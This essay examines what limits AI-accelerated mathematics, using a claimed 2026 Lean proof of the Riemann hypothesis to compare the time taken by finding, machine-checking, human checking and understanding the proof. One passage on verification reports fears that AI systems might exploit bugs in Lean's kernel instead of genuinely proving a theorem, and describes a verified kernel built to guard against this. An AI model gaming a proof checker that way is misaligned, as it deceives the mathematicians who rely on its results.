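In his essay, Amodei lists five factors that limit what plentiful intelligence can achieve. He wrote the list for the sciences and society in general, so it is useful for testing what is special about mathematics.

| Factor | In physics, biology and medicine | In mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells, animals and patients take their own time | Long sequential calculations, slow software |
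| Need for data | Accelerators and telescopes produce too little | Calculated examples, which anyone with a machine can make |
| Intrinsic complexity | Chaotic systems, the chemistry of the body | Calculations with no known shortcut |
| Constraints from humans | Trial rules, laws, public acceptance | Mostly other people's time to check and absorb results |
| Physical laws | Limits on everything, including machines | The same limits on machines |

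Mathematics and empirical science differ most in their need for data. Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where clever theorists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better. The lack of data is most extreme in quantum gravity, the search for a theory that joins Einstein's gravity to quantum mechanics. The Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, collides protons at an energy about 10^15 times too low to show quantum effects of gravity directly. With the same magnets, a ring that could show them would be roughly 2,500 light years around.

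Intrinsic complexity is the factor that looks most similar in mathematics and empirical science, but chaotic systems limit the two differently. Amodei points out that even an extremely powerful AI could predict a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, only slightly further ahead than people can now. Suppose small errors grow tenfold every year. An astronomer who measures the starting positions to ten digits can forecast for about ten years, and a measurement a million times more precise adds only six more years. A mathematician who studies the same equations can specify the starting positions exactly. Following the orbits for 1,000 years then requires about 1,000 extra digits in the calculation, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

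Chaos limits astronomers mainly because they lack data, and it hardly limits mathematicians at all. Mathematicians still face the complexity of searching through exponentially many cases, where knowing the starting point exactly doesn't help.

Amodei also thinks that other factors will limit AI at first, but that it will increasingly find ways round them, for instance by designing better instruments or helping to improve the clinical trial system. Mathematics should get past these limits sooner than other fields, since overcoming a lack of accelerator data, for example, may require a new accelerator.

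### AI research as a case in between

Experiments in AI research are calculations. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher trains a model with it and measures the result. Running the same code with the same data and random numbers should produce the same model, apart from small rounding differences. In principle the answer follows from the rules, as in mathematics, although nobody knows how to deduce it.

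Some information still has to come from outside the computation. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a developer who wants to know whether a product helps people has to let people use it. Duraisamy expects AI to take over the tasks where telling success from failure takes few resources and little effort. By that test, checking whether code runs faster is close to mathematics, unlike judging whether research is good science.

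Extra spending also speeds up AI research less than it speeds up a search through cases. A training run adjusts the model many thousands of times, and each adjustment starts from the result of the one before. More chips can make each adjustment faster or let it use more data, but with diminishing returns.

AI research differs from mathematics most in the scale of its experiments. Experiments take up a large part of an AI company's spending, and the researchers Forethought interviewed expected limited computing power to hold them back.

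| | Pure mathematics | AI research | Drug development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the world have to supply information? | No | Some | Yes |
| Can money shorten the wait? | Usually | Partly | Partly |
| Is the waiting a small part of the work? | Yes, in the recorded cases | No | No |

An argument about bottlenecks in AI research therefore doesn't carry over to mathematics unchanged. Anyone who thinks AI research will stall for lack of computing can still expect mathematics to speed up enormously, because the two fields are roughly alike in the first row of the table but differ in the last. The reverse inference is worse, because fast progress in mathematics in 2026 is weak evidence that AI research will go equally fast.

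### What happened outside mathematics in 2026

If the three premises are right, AI should have moved fastest in fields where answers follow from definitions and a computer can check them, and more slowly where answers depend on experiments. This is roughly what happened in the autumn of 2026, though the evidence is uneven across fields.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes dozens of open problems in mathematics solved within a few months by AI systems or by people with heavy AI help. This doesn't measure a speed-up, because the paper doesn't count how many such problems people used to solve in the same time. AI use has been measured. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, when 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Both months came before the famous results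 of September and October.

Theoretical computer science advanced at almost the same pace as mathematics. It studies idealised computers, so, as the Defector essay notes, it is as deductive as mathematics. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page preprint on the exponent of matrix multiplication that OpenAI released on 24 November. The October release had brought the exponent down to 2.25. OpenAI claims in the preprint that it can't go any lower, contrary to the long-held hope of getting it arbitrarily close to 2.

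The claim is that any circuit for multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The proof is by contradiction and uses a different task, checking that none of several lists contains a repeated entry. If matrix multiplication took fewer operations, circuits for that task could be smaller than an older theorem allows. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the bound is 500 million multiplications, against 10^12 for the school method. If the proof holds, it gives a rare substantial lower bound on a calculation that people run constantly, though it leaves plenty of room for better programs.

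The Lean check covers only circuits without division, a narrower claim than the paper's, and nobody had announced an independent review by late November, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). The evidence is even weaker for the claim that Claude proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. *The Machines Have Done Their Homework*, in the personal newsletter The Random Archivist, reports that Anthropic published the proof with about 73,000 lines of Lean.

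Physics gives a better test because it includes both calculation and experiment, and the same people and AI models work on both. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague asked other physicists for results they had worked out but never published, so that no model could have memorised the answers. Kagan-Kans (2026) writes in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that each problem takes a leading expert about a day. Leading models solved about 60% of the problems in September, and GPT-6 Astra then solved nearly 90%. Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) later put Astra's score at 49 out of 50, at under $3 a problem. The scores may differ because several physicists found small mistakes in their own answers after Astra disagreed with them.

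AI did about as well in the calculating side of physics as in mathematics, but the experimental side looks different. Huxiu reports no major physical discovery led by AI, and says AI hasn't taken over quantum gravity because there is no experimental verdict. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher spent 400 million tokens on a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed. That failure is weak evidence, because OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem, more than 300 times as many, and nobody knows what the same effort would do for gravity.

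Physicists also lack a general equivalent of Lean. Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟* describes a researcher who let ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a draft paper together, which they did in hours but which took weeks of human work to check. Huxiu reports that submissions to the high-energy theory section of the main preprint archive rose by about 30% in a year, after two decades in which annual growth never exceeded 8%. The increase may reflect more research, or only that each paper takes less effort to write.

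Even if AI systems are already good at physics, their discoveries may also take years to confirm. Einstein published general relativity in 1915, and astronomers tested its prediction about the bending of starlight four years later. If an AI system had written down the right theory of quantum gravity in October 2026, nobody would know yet, and the record would look the same as it does now. The absence of discoveries after a few months is therefore weak evidence about whether the models can make them. It does fit the premise that physicists have to wait for experiments and observations, but that wait limits their ability to confirm a theory, not to think of one.

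A test like Raju's would be harder to run in biology because it would need unpublished answers from laboratories. Each answer would take weeks of lab work, whereas Raju's contributors needed a day of calculation. The contrast between biology and mathematics therefore rests more on the arguments of people like Amodei and Duraisamy than on anything measured in 2026.

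## Checking and understanding proofs as a second fixed share

After a proof is found, someone has to check it, and other mathematicians will want to understand it. If AI finds proofs much faster but checking and understanding them take as long as before, these two steps can limit the pace of mathematics as much as a long calculation does, even for theorems that need no calculation.

Checking a proof by machine is a calculation. People check a proof by reading it for mistakes or, when a machine has checked the steps, by making sure that the formal statement has the intended meaning. Understanding a theorem means knowing why it is true, well enough to explain it and use its ideas elsewhere. Machine checking, human checking and understanding can be compared in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026, where they took very different amounts of time.

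### What machine checking took

Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, and that volunteers counted 175,187 files and about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in it. Alpöge's own timeline covers 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November.

Lean compiles the author's code, with all its shortcuts, into a fully spelled-out proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that proof step by step. Mathematicians also run other, independently written kernels, since two such programs are unlikely to share a bug.

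| Job | Machine | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling the original 17.4 million lines | High-end server in Amazon's cloud | 21 hours |
| Checking with nanoda, an independent kernel | 80 threads | 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| Checking with con-leche, a newer kernel | 64 threads | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| Compiling a later, compact version | 12 cores, 24 gigabytes of memory | 1 to 2 hours |

The compilation times come from ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, which doesn't give the server's core count. The kernel times come from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a log that Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept as he ran the checks. His own compilation finished at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, so it took less than 17 hours unless he had the files in advance.

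The kernels needed far less time than the compiler. The kernel nanoda used about 37 thread-hours (a thread is one stream of instructions) and con-leche used 3.5, so a better program cut the work roughly tenfold. Dividing the job also made a large difference. Lean's official kernel had accepted all the files, one by one, within about an hour and a half of the end of compilation. When Sutherland ran it on a single thread over the whole proof at once, it still had not finished on the morning of 22 November.

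The 41 days come to 984 hours, and one compilation adds 21, for a total of 1,005. Machine checking therefore took about 2.1% of the elapsed time. If Alpöge and Claude had found and written the proof instantly, the project would still have taken 21 hours, which limits the speedup to a factor of about 48.

That percentage could be too low or too high. Alpöge and Claude presumably compiled parts of the proof many times while they were writing it, and counting those runs would raise the share. Quanta Magazine described months of expert-guided work, not six weeks. With three months of work, the share would fall to about 1% and the ceiling would rise to about 100. A bigger server might also cut the compile time, down to a limit set by the library's sequential depth, which nobody seems to have published.

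Rethinking the proof then made this calculation much shorter. Volunteers first tried to shrink the library by deleting code that the final theorems never used, but this removed at most about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, and his colleagues released a version of about 76,000 lines, 229 times shorter than the original. According to ITHome, Claude wrote all the code under the researchers' direction. Sernau's method expanded the definitions until the proof became one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries, and repackaged it. Some parts needed completely new arguments.

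### What people had to check

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof. Does the formal statement match the theorem people care about? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement and not a subtly different one? Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

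The Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean FRO, a non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the joint statement, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

People had to judge only the first question by reading, and Alpöge had made that easy by using Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis. The definition is about one line of code and excludes the zeta function's zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Experts had examined it long before anyone used it in a proof. According to Sutherland's log, the five main theorems and everything their statements depend on total 51,692 definitions and theorems, compared with 1,468,418 for the full proof. Human checking was quick partly because people had already spent years building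 and vetting Mathlib.

The last question became more worrying in 2026 because AI systems had become good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people feared that one might exploit a bug instead of proving what it was asked to prove. Joachim Breitner, who created con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an AI agent try this unless asked to, but he still wanted a kernel that comes with a proof of its own reliability.

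Con-leche's proof shows that whenever the kernel accepts a piece of mathematics, a matching structure exists in set theory, so the kernel can't accept a false theorem unless set theory is inconsistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and this proof under Breitner's supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, so the reasoning is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now get through only if several independently written programs failed on the same step.

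Older computer proofs took people much longer to check. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof of Kepler's conjecture and were 99% certain it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. The slow part of the formal check that followed was translating the argument into formal language, which AI systems can now do quickly. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, while a community project with the same goal had been under way since 2024.

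### Tao's bottleneck

Terence Tao has argued that when AI makes ideas easy to produce, verification becomes the bottleneck. If verification means establishing that a proof is correct, the Riemann proof is evidence against this claim, since checking it took about a day after six weeks of work.

Tao's point applies better to proofs that exist only in prose. Buzzard estimates that about 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with some Lean code, which leaves roughly 400 without any. If each of those took an expert 40 hours to referee, the total would be 16,000 hours, or eight working years. Once AI systems formalise everything they prove, most of this work disappears, and people need to read only the statements.

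Verification can also mean understanding what a proof contains and judging whether its ideas are good, which no kernel does. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Tao places the proof at the far end of a range from proofs people can read to proofs that exist only in Lean.

### How far people understood the proof

Alpöge could not explain the whole proof when he released it. According to Hindustan Times, he wrote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, which few people know in full.

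Its length was another obstacle, since reading 17.4 million lines at one line a second would take 604 eight-hour days. Almost none of the files contained a comment. Several newspapers repeated Alpöge's figure of more than 250,000 pages for a written version, but he said on 23 November that it was a joke (Techno-Science, *Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). Sernau's team released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines alongside the compact one.

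Within ten days of the release, Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, working with several AI models, published an account of the main argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by very high powers but can't be large enough for that. This conflict leads to the estimates behind the exponent 1/2. A version of Rubinstein's account from 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

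Two fuller expositions also appeared, one of 1,687 pages from the rh-lean-roadmap project and one of 1,155 pages from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. AI systems did much of the writing, and by 30 November no independent mathematician had reviewed either one completely. At five pages an hour, a fast pace for unfamiliar mathematics, the shorter one would take 231 hours to read, or nearly eight weeks at 30 hours a week. AI has therefore made explanations much quicker to write, but people still read them at the same speed.

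Estimates of how long understanding will take differ widely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* predicts that mathematicians will spend the next few months looking for insights, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that distilling the ideas will take years.

### Amdahl's law applied to one person

The blogger dynomight's estimate of a 50% gain in productivity, despite steps that went from hours to minutes, is Amdahl's law at the scale of one working day. Suppose AI made the steps it helped with 20 times faster. For an overall speed-up of 1.5, the steps it didn't help with must have taken 65% of the time:

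s = (1/1.5 − 1/20) / (1 − 1/20) = 0.65

Making the helped steps instant would raise the gain only from 50% to 54%. To do much better, dynomight would need AI that helps with the other 65%.

The same 50% could also arise if AI created new work. Suppose it made every step 20 times faster, but checking and digesting its answers took 62% of the old working time. The total would be 5% plus 62%, or about two thirds of the old time, and the speed-up would again be about 1.5. An AI system that made fewer mistakes and explained itself better could then help a lot without being any faster. Since dynomight describes AI as poor at some steps, the first explanation probably accounts for more of the loss. The estimate is one person's impression and is not based on recorded hours.

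### How progress could stall

In August 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt described a scenario in which mathematical progress stalls even though AI is superhuman at mathematics. The scenario is consistent if progress means growth in what mathematicians understand.

Suppose mathematicians spend 30% of their working time absorbing other people's results and the rest producing their own, and AI systems take over all the production. Mathematicians who then spend all their time absorbing results can absorb at most 3.3 times as many as before, so progress levels off at that rate however many theorems the AI systems prove.

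If AI-written proofs take four times as long to absorb as human ones, the same mathematicians would take in only 83% as many results as they do today. The first version of the Riemann proof was probably much more than four times as hard to absorb, and Sernau's version was much easier than the first, so a lot depends on how good AI systems become at explaining.

Litt has been wrong about the speed of AI. In December 2024 he bet at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would not be proved by the end of 2026, and he lost, according to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. This doesn't weaken his scenario, which already assumes superhuman AI.

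### Theorems or understanding

One reply is that research can continue without people checking or understanding each proof, because later proofs can use any theorem that a kernel has accepted. In November, volunteers combined Alpöge's result with existing Lean code to prove Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the combined proof passed its checks. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. Its proof assumes three outside theorems that nobody had yet compared fully with the published versions, so this result is not established to the same standard.

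Mathematicians had also published thousands of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis. They can now drop that assumption from many of these results without understanding the proof of the hypothesis.

Whether the reply succeeds depends on what mathematics is for. Someone who wants as many true theorems as possible can stop once the kernel accepts the proof. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that the object of mathematics is to ask why, and that this proof "doesn't answer it at all", so for him the project isn't finished. The table starts from the 41 days it took to find the proof and shows how much faster such a project could become if finding the proof took no time.

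| The project is finished when | Time that remains | Share of elapsed time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proof as short as Sernau's compiles | 2 hours | 0.2% | 493 |
| The original proof compiles | 21 hours | 2.1% | 48 |
| The Lean community certifies it | 1 day | 2.4% | 42 |
| Specialists understand it, if that takes three months | 90 days | 69% | 1.5 |
| The Clay Mathematics Institute can consider a prize | At least 2 years | 95% | 1.06 |

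The three months are an assumption, but the two years come from the institute's rules, which require at least that long a wait after publication as well as general acceptance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. If we measure mathematics by theorems, thinking can still get much faster before checking limits progress, but if we measure it by understanding, AI that finds proofs faster than Claude did would barely matter for a project like this one.

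Understanding used to take a much smaller share of the time. Suppose people working without AI would have needed 20 years to find the proof and one more to absorb it. Absorbing it would have taken 4.8% of the total, so speeding up only the search could make the whole project at most 21 times faster. Once finding the proof takes 41 days, the same year of absorbing is 90% of the total. AI has then made finding the proof about 174 times faster, but finding and understanding it together only 19 times faster, which is already close to the limit.

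These two measures may not be independent, because understanding one proof can help people find the next theorem. Alpöge chose the general approach and recognised which simple case to imitate before Claude took over. If the next major proof needs someone to do the same with the ideas in this one, the months or years people take to understand this proof will also slow the production of theorems. But by Alpöge's account Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and Claude also did most of the shortening of the proof. If AI systems learn to choose the approach as well, theorem production can continue without waiting for people to understand earlier proofs.
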